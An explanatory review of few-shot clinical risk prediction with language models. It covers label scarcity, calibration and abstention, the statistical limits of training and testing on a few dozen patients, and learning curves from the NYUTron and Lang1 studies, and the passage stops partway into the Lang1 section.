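# Few-shot clinical prediction with language models: how scarce labels limit accuracy and reliability

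## What few-shot clinical prediction is and how it is judged

Few-shot clinical prediction means predicting a patient's diagnosis or outcome with a model that has only a small number of past patients to learn from, anywhere from one to a few hundred. For example, *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark built from Stanford Medicine's electronic records, includes the task of predicting which patients leaving the hospital will receive a first celiac diagnosis within a year. The training data for this task cover 1,392 patients, 48 of whom went on to get the diagnosis. Another 8 such patients are in the validation set, which is used to choose a model's settings, and 13 are in the test set.

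Each patient is a labelled example, meaning a record paired with the answer the model has to learn to predict. The hospital has plenty of negative examples but too few positive ones. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, say that training usually requires hundreds or thousands of patients, and that needing only a few tens would make prediction possible for rare diseases. Language models may achieve this because they have already been trained on enormous amounts of text (or, in some cases, on millions of patients' records), so the 48 patients don't have to supply everything the model learns. A model's accuracy is a separate question from whether its output also shows a clinician when not to rely on it, and a model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

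### Why labels are scarce

The most obvious reason for having few examples is that a condition is rare. Wornow and colleagues note that some conditions affect only a small group among the millions of patients in a health system, and more money does not produce more cases. A new disease is also rare in the records at first, even if it soon becomes common. Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2025), in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, list newness, along with law and privacy, among the reasons a hospital may have too few examples of a task.

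Some labels require no manual annotation. In *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, a review of 110 studies, Spasic and Nenadic (2020) observe that hospital records already contain events such as death in hospital or readmission, and that the larger datasets mostly relied on such labels. Diagnosis codes also require almost no annotation, but a code shows only that someone entered it. The celiac label in EHRSHOT's *Benchmark Tasks* is a code rather than a biopsy result, so a patient with celiac disease who was never tested for it counts as a negative.

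For most other labels, a clinician has to go through the chart. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, a 2018 review, reported that even well-resourced national consortia mostly had expert-checked sets of 100 to 300 patients. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) recruited clinicians to mark 300 intensive-care notes by whether the writer thought the patient was getting better or worse. Fifteen clinicians signed up over two years, and ten quit. The whole process took about 15 months, and the 300 notes, meant as a pilot, became the final dataset. The five remaining clinicians all agreed on 32 of the 300.

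Researchers usually speed up labelling by paying crowd workers online, but they can't do this with patient notes because the notes are confidential. Consent rules and data law also make it hard to pool patients across hospitals. Most of the studies that Spasic and Nenadic reviewed used records from the researchers' own institutions, which limits the number of patients. Hospitals also write notes differently, so a model trained at one may learn local habits that mean nothing at others.

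### Forecasting and reading out

Information extraction means taking facts stated in a text, such as a pathology report's statement that a tumour has spread to the bone, and putting them into a table. In forecasting, the answer is not in the text. For example, when a patient leaves the hospital, the record does not state whether they will be diagnosed with celiac disease in the next year.

In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (2026), researchers used a model first to extract other illnesses and sites of metastasis from cancer patients' notes, and then to score each patient's survival prospects. They could check the extracted facts against a hand-compiled table, but they could check the survival scores only against what later happened to the patients.

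The two jobs need very different numbers of labels. When the answer is in the text, one labelled report goes a long way towards settling what a phrase means. *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction*, a review of work on urological cancers, cites an extraction model that began to level off at 128 annotated reports. A forecast has chance in it. Two patients can leave with identical records, and one gets the diagnosis while the other doesn't, so a single label is weak evidence about the risk they shared. Telling a 5% risk from a 10% risk takes many patients of the same kind. Good results at reading out are therefore poor evidence that a model can forecast from the same number of labels. (Reading out has its own hard cases, where a note only implies its answer. The clinicians who agreed on 32 notes out of 300 were working on one of those.)

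### Four ways to use a language model

A language model is a network of numerical weights, often billions, trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some clinical versions work on sequences of medical codes instead of words. The four common ways to get a prediction about a patient from such a model differ in what the labelled examples change. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, tried all four on Stanford's tasks.

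In zero-shot use, the prompt contains an instruction and the patient's record but no labelled examples. Hegselmann and colleagues asked the model for a "Yes" or a "No", took the probability it assigned to each word, and rescaled the two to add up to one. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, advises caution about treating such numbers as risk estimates because nobody has fitted them to outcomes. The hospital still needs labelled patients to check whether the predictions are good.

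In-context learning puts labelled examples into the prompt, before the new patient's record. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only predictions made with that prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the prompt. Patient records are much longer than the short language exercises in that paper. Hegselmann and colleagues stopped at six examples when using full records, because more would have taken too much computing. More examples can be used when each record is only a dozen lab values.

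A frozen model with a trained head uses the language model only to turn each record into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The labels then train a small classifier, the head, on those numbers. The head is usually a logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the embedding, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. The labels set w and b and nothing else. That is less modest than it sounds. The main model in Hegselmann and colleagues' study produces 4,096 numbers per patient, so the head has 4,097 weights to set, from perhaps 96 patients. In practice, a penalty that keeps the weights small has to make up the difference.

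Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to change the model's weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows (a "rank" of 8), they have 65,536 weights together. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. LoRA's saving in memory and computing doesn't imply a matching saving in labels, because 65,536 weights in each of many matrices is still a great many to set from 96 patients.

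Brown and colleagues use "few-shot" only for examples in a prompt, while Wornow and colleagues use it for training, with "k-shot" meaning k positive and k negative examples. The wider sense, learning a task from few labelled examples by any method, covers both. Wornow and colleagues' k doesn't count all the labelled examples a model uses. In their protocol, a 48-shot model trains on 96 examples and then draws another 96 from the validation set to choose its settings, repeating positive patients where there are too few. Half of its training examples are positive, compared with only 1.3% of real cases, so its probabilities will tend to be far too high unless somebody corrects for the difference.

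### Measuring a prediction

In this invented example, two models each give ten patients a probability of developing a disease, and two of the ten then develop it.

| Patient | Developed the disease | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60% | 9% |
| 2 | no | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 8% |
| 4 | no | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | no | 15% | 3% |
| 6 | no | 10% | 2% |
| 7 | no | 10% | 2% |
| 8 | no | 5% | 1% |
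| 9 | no | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | no | 5% | 1% |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome, here 20%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. Two sick patients and eight healthy ones form 16 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. Model A ranks 15 of these pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Its one error is scoring patient 2, who is healthy, above patient 3, who is sick. Model B ranks both sick patients above all the healthy ones, so its AUROC is 1. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

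AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and recall is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. A common way to estimate the area is to average the precision at each sick patient's place in the ranking. For Model A, precision is 1 at patient 1 and 2/3 at patient 3, which gives an average of 0.83. Model B again gets 1. A model that ranks patients at random scores about the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.3 would be poor in this example but very good for celiac disease, which is much rarer.

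Researchers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC for rare outcomes, but others contest this advice. The argument for AUPRC is that it reflects how many of a model's alarms are false. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object that it ignores patients correctly predicted not to have the outcome, and that it mixes ranking performance with prevalence. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUPRC is not generally the better measure for rare outcomes, and warn that it can favour improvements in groups where the outcome is more common. AUPRC is still useful when false alarms are the main concern, as long as the prevalence is reported with it.

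Model B ranks the patients better than Model A, but its probabilities are much too low. They add up to 0.36 expected cases, and there were 2. Model A's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so they are at least right on average. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should develop the disease. AUROC cannot detect Model B's poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

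Predictions can also be miscalibrated by being too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The calibration slope falls below 1 when this happens. A simple correction can often fix both faults by adjusting the probabilities without changing how patients are ranked. But fitting the correction requires its own set of labelled patients, which the hospital is short of.

Two common measures summarize such errors in a single number. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.09 and Model B scores 0.168. Predicting the prevalence, 20%, for every patient would score 0.16, so Model B does worse than that even though it ranks patients perfectly. This comparison is essential with rare outcomes, because a very low score can come from predictions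 that don't distinguish between patients. At a prevalence of 1.3%, predicting 1.3% for everyone scores about 0.013.

Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping patients by predicted risk, finding the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. With patients 1 to 5 in one group and 6 to 10 in the other, Model A's error is 0.07 and Model B's is 0.178. The result depends heavily on the grouping: Model A's error is zero with all ten patients in one group and 0.22 with each patient in a separate group. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot, which shows where on the risk scale the predictions are wrong.

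None of this settles whether using the model would do any good. Net benefit comes closer, because it starts from a decision. Say that doctors will order a further test for anyone with a risk of 10% or more. That threshold implies that they accept up to nine unnecessary tests to find one case, so each false alarm counts for one ninth of a case found. With n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

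Model A flags seven patients, two of them sick, for a net benefit of 0.144. Testing everybody gives 0.111. Model B flags nobody and gets 0, so at this threshold doctors would do better to ignore it and test all ten. Van Calster and colleagues consider net benefit and a calibration plot as essential to report as AUROC, but *A Critical Methodological Review* (2026), on diagnosing appendicitis in children, found that studies seldom report net benefit.

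Abstention means that the model gives no prediction for a case and passes it to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases for which the model gives a prediction. A simple rule would classify patients with a predicted probability of 50% or more as high risk and those under 10% as low risk, and pass everyone in between to a clinician. Under that rule, Model A gives predictions for patients 1, 8, 9 and 10, a coverage of 40%, and all four are correct. Patient 3, whom it had ranked too low, goes to a clinician. Model B never gives a probability above 9%, so it classifies all ten patients as low risk. For patients 1 and 3 that is false reassurance, a confident low-risk prediction for someone who goes on to develop the disease.

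## What statistics allows with a few dozen labelled patients

Model B's false reassurance was easy to spot because the table included every patient's outcome. A hospital with a few dozen labelled patients has to use them to train the model, correct its probabilities, decide when it should abstain, and check whether all of this worked. Patients used for one of these tasks mostly can't be reused for the others. Statistical theory gives a rough minimum number of labelled patients for each task. The minimum for training depends on the model's earlier training, but the limits on testing apply to any model, however good.

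### Training

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients with the outcome for every model weight to be estimated. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) describes this rule as too simple, because the number of patients needed also depends on how common and how predictable the outcome is. Its method is to calculate the required sample size in several ways and use the largest result.

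One calculation concerns the overall risk. To estimate an outcome's prevalence φ to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes

n = (1.96 / d)² × φ(1 − φ)

patients. For a 10% risk and a margin of 5 points, that is 139. This buys very little, since a model that knows only the overall risk gives every patient the same prediction. Five points is also a generous margin. For an outcome with a prevalence of 1%, a margin of half a point would be more useful, and it takes 1,522 patients.

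Another calculation limits overfitting. A model fitted to few patients picks up accidents of those patients, and its predictions for new ones come out too extreme. The shrinkage factor S is the number by which the weights would have to be multiplied to undo this, so S = 0.9 means cutting them by 10%. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* gives the formula, which that paper takes from Riley and colleagues:

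n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S)]

P is the number of weights, excluding the constant. R² is the Cox-Snell R-squared, a measure of how much of the outcome the predictors explain. With 20 weights, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the formula gives 1,698 patients.

For rare outcomes, an R² of 0.1 is close to the highest possible value, which is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome but only 0.11 when 1% do. If 20 predictors achieved 15% of the 0.11 maximum, the formula would require about 10,800 patients, of whom 108 would have the outcome.

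The formula can also estimate how many weights a given number of patients can support. The 96 training patients of a 48-shot model are enough for about one weight if R² is 0.1, and about four if it is 0.3. The head in Hegselmann and colleagues' study has 4,097. The formula assumes regression without a penalty, so it doesn't strictly apply to that head, but a penalty only partly solves the problem because its strength usually has to be estimated from the same few patients. Riley and colleagues point out that the estimated penalty tends to be too weak when a small sample happens to make a model look excellent, which is when a strong penalty matters most.

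A simulation by Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, shows how bad this gets. They built a reference model of complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, and treated it as the truth. The reference model has ten weights and an AUROC of 0.76, and 68% of the women have complications. They then drew 1,000 training sets of the same size and fitted a new model to each. The last column below gives the width of the range that holds 95% of the 1,000 predictions for each woman, averaged over all the women.

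| Method | Women in training set | Mean AUROC | Calibration slope: mean (95% range) | Spread of one woman's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 75 | 0.68 | 0.45 (0.17 to 0.83) | 66 points |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 456 | 0.75 | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.14) | 25 points |
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 75 | 0.70 | 1.80 (0.34 to 7.15) | 42 points |
| Logistic regression, ridge penalty | 456 | 0.74 | 1.10 (0.82 to 1.50) | 22 points |
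| Gradient boosting | 75 | 0.64 | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.24) | 88 points |
| Gradient boosting | 456 | 0.67 | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) | 88 points |

The ridge penalty pulls all the weights towards zero. With it, models trained on 75 women have an average AUROC only 0.06 below the truth. But a woman's predicted risk varies by 42 percentage points depending on which 75 women are in the training set. A hospital has only one training set, and its model could have a calibration slope of 0.34, with predictions far too extreme, or of 7.15, with nearly all predictions close to the average. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did worse and barely improved when trained on more women.

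The larger sample, 456, is the minimum the older formulas recommend for this task. At that size, the ridge model still had only a 62% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. A Bayesian version of the penalty needed about 1,000 women to raise that chance to 90%. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) also criticises aiming for a good average. In one of its examples, 300 patients were enough for an expected slope of 0.9, but the slopes of individual models still varied widely.

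The same instability appears in data from real patients. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to 500 patients, 35 of whom died. They then refitted the model to bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the same patients with repeats allowed. One patient had a predicted risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 58%.

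Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, turn such an interval into a number of patients:

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

If a doctor estimated the risk by counting outcomes among patients just like this one, this is how many patients would give an equally uncertain estimate. For the heart-attack patient it is roughly 11, from a training set of 500. A model could abstain whenever this number is too low. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a minimum of ten as a possible start. That looks lenient, because the heart-attack patient would just pass with a risk somewhere between 8% and 58%.

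More patients would not remove all of this uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues trained models to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. When they varied only the training sample, the predicted risk for the same patient spread over an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When they also varied the modelling method, the way of measuring the tumour, and the hospital that supplied the patients, the spread with 10,000 patients was 39 points, although the average AUROC remained above 0.9. Some of that spread comes from applying models trained in Rome or Malmö to patients in Leuven, which a hospital avoids by using its own records. The hospital must still choose how to measure the tumour and build the model, and a few dozen patients can't show which choice is best.

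The sample-size calculations so far assume a model fitted from scratch. A pretrained model may need fewer patients, and Riley and colleagues' advice on updating an existing model suggests how many fewer. If the existing model is sound except that its predicted risks are too high or too low overall, the hospital needs to re-estimate only the constant, which brings the requirement back to 139 patients for a 10% outcome. If the predicted risks are also too spread out or too close together, the hospital must estimate one weight as well. The overfitting formula requires 85 patients for that at the R² used above, so 139 is still enough. A language model that already produced a good risk score would therefore need only 139 patients, while one with no useful information about the outcome would need the full 1,698 or more.

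Another way to use a language model's knowledge is to prompt it for expectations before it receives any patient data. *AutoElicit* (2024) prompts models such as GPT-4 Turbo to act as an expert in the field and give a probability distribution for each weight. Combining these distributions with labelled data gave better predictions from fewer examples than starting with no expectations. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) estimates the saving in data for side effects in clinical trials. Using 80% of the data with a language model's expectations worked at least as well as using all of it with expectations from earlier trials. That saving is useful but much smaller than the difference between 1,698 and 139, and it comes from a different kind of problem.

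Nobody can yet say where a given language model falls between those two numbers. The minimum sample size is hard to determine even for models without pretraining. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call it an unresolved challenge for prediction models in general.

### Testing

Pretraining may reduce the number of patients needed for training, but it does nothing for the test. The celiac disease test set in EHRSHOT has 13 positive patients and 1,242 negative ones. Suppose that a model gets an AUROC of 0.75 on them. The usual formula for the standard error, published by Hanley and McNeil in 1982, is

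SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

A is the AUROC, m the number of positives and n the number of negatives. Q₁ = A / (2 − A) is the approximate chance that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For the celiac test set, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643, and the three terms in the bracket are 0.19, 0.45 and 99.7. Dividing their sum by mn = 16,146 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.079. The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from about 0.60 (poor) to 0.90 (excellent).

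Almost all of this error comes from the 13 positives. The third term dominates, and once it is divided by m × n, the number of negatives practically cancels out. A million negatives would still leave a standard error of 0.079. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either side would take about 124 positives, which at this prevalence means some 12,000 test patients. (A simplified formula in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces m and n inside the bracket with half the total number of patients. It gives 0.068, which is still far too much error for most purposes.)

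If two models score 0.72 and 0.78 on these patients, they may well be equally good. Testing both on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, since a patient who is hard for one model to rank is often hard for the other. But even if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again about 0.08, which is larger than the 0.06 gap between the scores.

Calibration is no easier to check. Suppose the model's probabilities add up to 13 expected cases, and 13 are observed. The standard error of the logarithm of observed over expected cases is √((1 − φ) / (Nφ)), where N is the total number of patients and φ is the proportion who are cases. Here it is 0.28, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.72 for the true ratio. A model that looks perfectly calibrated on average could therefore be predicting 70% too many cases or 40% too few. Riley, Snell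 and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing models on new patients are too small to give reliable answers.

### Correcting for prevalence

Training on equal numbers of positives and negatives inflates a model's probabilities, but the remedy is cheap. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in odds (a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p)):

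odds given the record = odds before seeing the record × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common such a record is among patients with the outcome than among patients without it. Picking training patients by their outcome changes the odds before seeing the record but leaves the likelihood ratio alone. So if a share s of the training patients had the outcome, and the prevalence in the hospital is π,

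corrected odds = model's odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [s / (1 − s)]

With balanced training data, s / (1 − s) is 1. A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9, and a prevalence of 1% gives odds of 1/99. Their product is 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. A score of 0.5 means a risk of 1%, and the score has to reach 0.99 for the risk to be 50%. For a logistic regression head, the correction is to add ln(1/99), or about −4.6, to the constant b. AUROC is the same with or without the correction, so it can't show whether the correction was made.

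The correction requires a good estimate of the prevalence. A score of 0.9 becomes a risk of 4% if the prevalence is 0.5%, but 16% if it is 2%. The correction also shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so it can't fix a calibration slope of 0.34. It assumes that the sick patients in the training set resemble future ones, which is doubtful if the hospital found its 48 cases by looking for obvious ones.

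Zero-shot predictions are harder to correct. Nobody knows what prevalence of celiac disease is implicit in a language model's predictions, so the formula has no value for s. The hospital has to use labelled patients to estimate the shift instead, which takes 139 patients when 10% have the outcome.

### Deciding when to abstain

Once the probabilities are right, working out when to abstain is simple. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, traces the idea to Chow's analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Suppose that a wrong answer costs E, passing the case to a clinician costs R, and a right answer costs nothing. For a patient with probability p of the outcome, the better of the two answers is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so its expected cost is E × min(p, 1 − p). The model should therefore abstain when

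min(p, 1 − p) > R / E

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should refer every patient with a risk between 10% and 90%.

In medicine, false reassurance and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Suppose false reassurance has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1, and let p be the patient's probability of having the disease. Answering "low risk" has an expected loss of 100p, which is lower than that of referral only if p is below 1%. Answering "high risk" has an expected loss of 5(1 − p), which is lower only if p is above 80%. The model should refer everyone in between. For a disease with a prevalence of 1%, the average patient is already at the lower threshold.

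The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and few-shot probabilities are often inaccurate. If the hospital forgets to correct for prevalence, a patient with a true risk of 4% gets a score just above 0.8, and the model labels them high risk instead of referring them. If the training set is small, the same patient's score may fall above or below a limit depending on which patients were in the set.

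A hospital can instead choose the threshold by holding back some labelled patients and counting the errors among the cases the model accepts. Suppose the model accepts 30 cases and makes no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁰, which falls to 5% only when r reaches 9.5%, so the true error rate could still be nearly one in ten. A single error in the 30 raises this upper limit to about 15%. Ruling out an error rate of 5% by the same standard takes 59 accepted cases without an error, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

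Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, build an abstention rule on this bound, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, which reduces to the calculation above when there are no errors. They also offer the simpler Hoeffding bound, but it gives a limit of 22% for the same 30 cases. When choosing among several thresholds, one may look good by luck, so their theorem divides the permitted 5% chance of being wrong by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, the limit for 30 error-free cases rises from 9.5% to 16%. If no threshold meets the hospital's target, the method returns none, which is the likely result with a few dozen patients and a strict target.

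For a rare disease, counting errors among accepted cases can be useless. At a prevalence of 1%, a model that labels everyone low risk has a 74% chance of getting 30 patients in a row right. The hospital needs to know what share of sick patients the model wrongly labels low risk. Even if the model makes this error for none of the 13 sick patients in the celiac test set, the true share could still be as high as 21%.

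### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one, even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The common "split" version has four steps:

1. Train the model, and set aside n labelled patients that played no part in the training. These are the calibration patients.
2. For each of them, record how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer.
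3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the limit.
4. For a new patient, put every answer that scores at or below the limit into the set.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction set can contain "yes", "no" or both, and is occasionally empty. A set with both answers is a kind of abstention. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true answer, not the share of cases the model answers.

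The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient is of the same kind as the n calibration patients, their score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order, so it falls at or below the limit at least 90% of the time. With eight calibration patients, the limit would be the score in position 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth patient, so the set has to include every answer. Coverage of 90% needs at least nine calibration patients if the set is to leave any answer out, and 95% needs at least 19.

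But the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Coverage with the set it has may be higher or lower. For continuous scores, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is the position from step 3.

| Calibration patients | Position k | Average coverage | Coverage in an unlucky case (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 72% |
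| 20 | 19 | 90% | 78% |
| 100 | 91 | 90% | 85% |

With 20 calibration patients, the hospital has a 39% chance of coverage below 90% and a 5% chance of coverage below about 78%. It cannot tell whether its coverage is below 90% without more labelled patients.

Coverage can also understate the error rate among the answers a clinician would act on. Suppose 90% coverage permits ten errors in 100 prediction sets, and half of the sets contain both possible answers. Those 50 can't be wrong, so all ten errors may fall among the other 50, an error rate of 20%. Dong and Shinnou therefore control errors among accepted answers instead of coverage.

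The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, answering "no" for everybody has 99% coverage and misses every sick patient. A separate guarantee for each class fixes this, with the limit for "yes" set using only calibration patients who have the disease. Any conformal method then needs at least nine positives for 90% coverage of the sick, and the celiac validation set has eight. Moving some of the 48 training positives into that set would make up the shortfall but leave fewer for training the model. Measured results for conformal methods on medical data are covered with the other abstention experiments.

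The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration patients together with the new ones would not change the probabilities. A new disease breaks this assumption. The first cases a hospital records are often the sickest, because doctors don't yet test anyone else. Later, testing spreads to milder cases, treatments change, and the disease itself may evolve. A limit set on the early patients then carries no guarantee for the later ones, and the sets can be small and wrong. If the only problem is that the disease was missing from the language model's training data, the sets are large and uninformative but the guarantee still holds.

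### How much the model already knows

In all of these calculations, what a model learned in pretraining is either irrelevant or something the researcher has to assume. Riley and colleagues' 2026 simulation method works with any kind of model, including neural networks, but the researcher must first assume the true relationship between predictors and outcome. For a pretrained model, the researcher would also have to know how much of that relationship the model has already learned, which is itself in question.

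Measurements from related models suggest that the number of labels saved by pretraining varies a great deal between tasks. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) estimated this saving on six tasks for models pretrained on heart traces, and found that it followed a power law in the number of labels. On three tasks with similar diagnostic standards, the exponent was between 1.8 and 2.6, so doubling the labels multiplied the saving by at least 3.4. On detecting structural heart disease, a task further from the pretraining data, the exponent was 0.42, so doubling the labels raised the saving by only about a third. *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (2026) found that pretrained models usually did better than identical ones trained from scratch, but not for every task, model size or number of labels.

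Neither study used a general language model, and both measured the benefit of pretraining by experiment rather than deriving it from a formula. A hospital could try the same for celiac disease by training on 12, 24 and 48 positive cases and measuring how much each increase helps. With only 13 positive cases to test on, it would struggle to detect an improvement smaller than about 0.15 in AUROC.

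## Learning curves of models fine-tuned on clinical notes

Training on 12, 24 and 48 celiac patients would give three points on a learning curve, which plots a model's performance against the number of labelled examples. Researchers can draw a much better curve for an outcome that a hospital has recorded thousands of times. They fine-tune the model on a small subset of the labelled patients, test it on many other patients, and repeat with bigger subsets. The model, the task and the test patients stay the same, so a steady improvement has to come from the extra labels.

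### NYUTron and readmission

*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model that the New York hospital group NYU Langone built from its own records and later ran on live discharge notes in a prospective trial. The researchers hid 15% of the words in 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients and trained a network with 109 million weights to fill them in. This stage needs no labels, because the hidden words are the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network to predict, from a discharge note, whether the patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, which happened to about 11% of patients.

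The model is small and old by current standards, but the experiment covers a wide range of label counts: 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 392,336. The main comparison was with gradient boosting on just four facts about each patient: length of stay, whether the admission was an emergency, a chronic illness score, and the number of recent emergency visits.

At 100 and 1,000 labelled notes, the two models had similar AUROCs. Between those sizes, NYUTron gained 0.073 and the simple model 0.040. Between 10,000 and 392,336 notes, a 39-fold increase, NYUTron gained another 0.022 and the simple model 0.006. NYUTron's gain over that range was about 0.013 per tenfold increase in labels, less than a fifth of its gain from 100 to 1,000. With all the labels, NYUTron reached 0.799, which was 0.054 better than the simple model. The language model was therefore clearly better only at label counts that rare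 diseases cannot supply. A hospital with 100 labelled notes could have done about as well with the simple model, which uses four facts and is much cheaper.

Even the tie is uncertain, because results at the small sizes varied so much from run to run. Jiang and colleagues trained each model five times at each size, using different random seeds, and compared the medians. At 100 notes, the standard deviation across the five runs ranged from 0.043 to 0.096 across models. (Jiang and colleagues call these figures "variance", but their methods section describes standard deviations.) At 1,000 notes, it had fallen to 0.004 for some models but was still 0.095 for others. With all the labels, NYUTron's was 0.002. If the standard deviation is 0.07, the difference between two medians of five runs has a standard error of about 0.05, so either model could have been 0.1 better than the other at 100 notes.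 A hospital would face more of this variation than the experiment did, because it would use one model and not the median of five.

The 100-note runs may also have benefited from labels not counted among the 100. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when the AUROC on a validation set stopped improving. They describe shrinking the data used for fine-tuning but not the validation set, which held about 49,000 labelled notes. A hospital with only 100 labels could not use a validation set of that size to decide when to stop. For the simple model, they chose settings by cross-validation, repeatedly splitting its own training notes, so the comparison at 100 notes may unfairly favour NYUTron.

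NYUTron reached an AUROC of around 0.75 with 10,000 labelled notes, while an identical network without pretraining needed 100,000. Models pretrained on web pages, Wikipedia and biomedical articles did about as well as the network without pretraining. GatorTron, whose pretraining text included notes from the University of Florida's hospitals, did about as well as NYUTron with all the labels but worse with 1,000. Pretraining on notes from the hospital that supplied the labels therefore helped most when labels were scarce, and enough labels made up for not having those notes.

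All these curves measure performance on patients discharged after the training period, which is how a hospital would use the model. This is harder than testing on notes from the training period. In one comparison, NYUTron's AUROC was 0.841 on notes from the same years as its training data and 0.802 on later ones. That drop is larger than its gain from increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to 392,336.

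### Lang1

Much of the same team then built a larger successor, Lang1, with versions of 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights, described in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained it on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from NYU Langone's records and 627 billion from the internet. They tested the models on five tasks: readmission within 30 days, death in hospital (just under 2% of admissions), length of stay, refusal of an insurance claim (12% to 14%), and a score for chronic illness. Predicting the chronic illness score is closer to extracting information than to forecasting, since admission notes usually mention a patient's chronic illnesses. All the test notes date from 2024, after the pretraining data ends.

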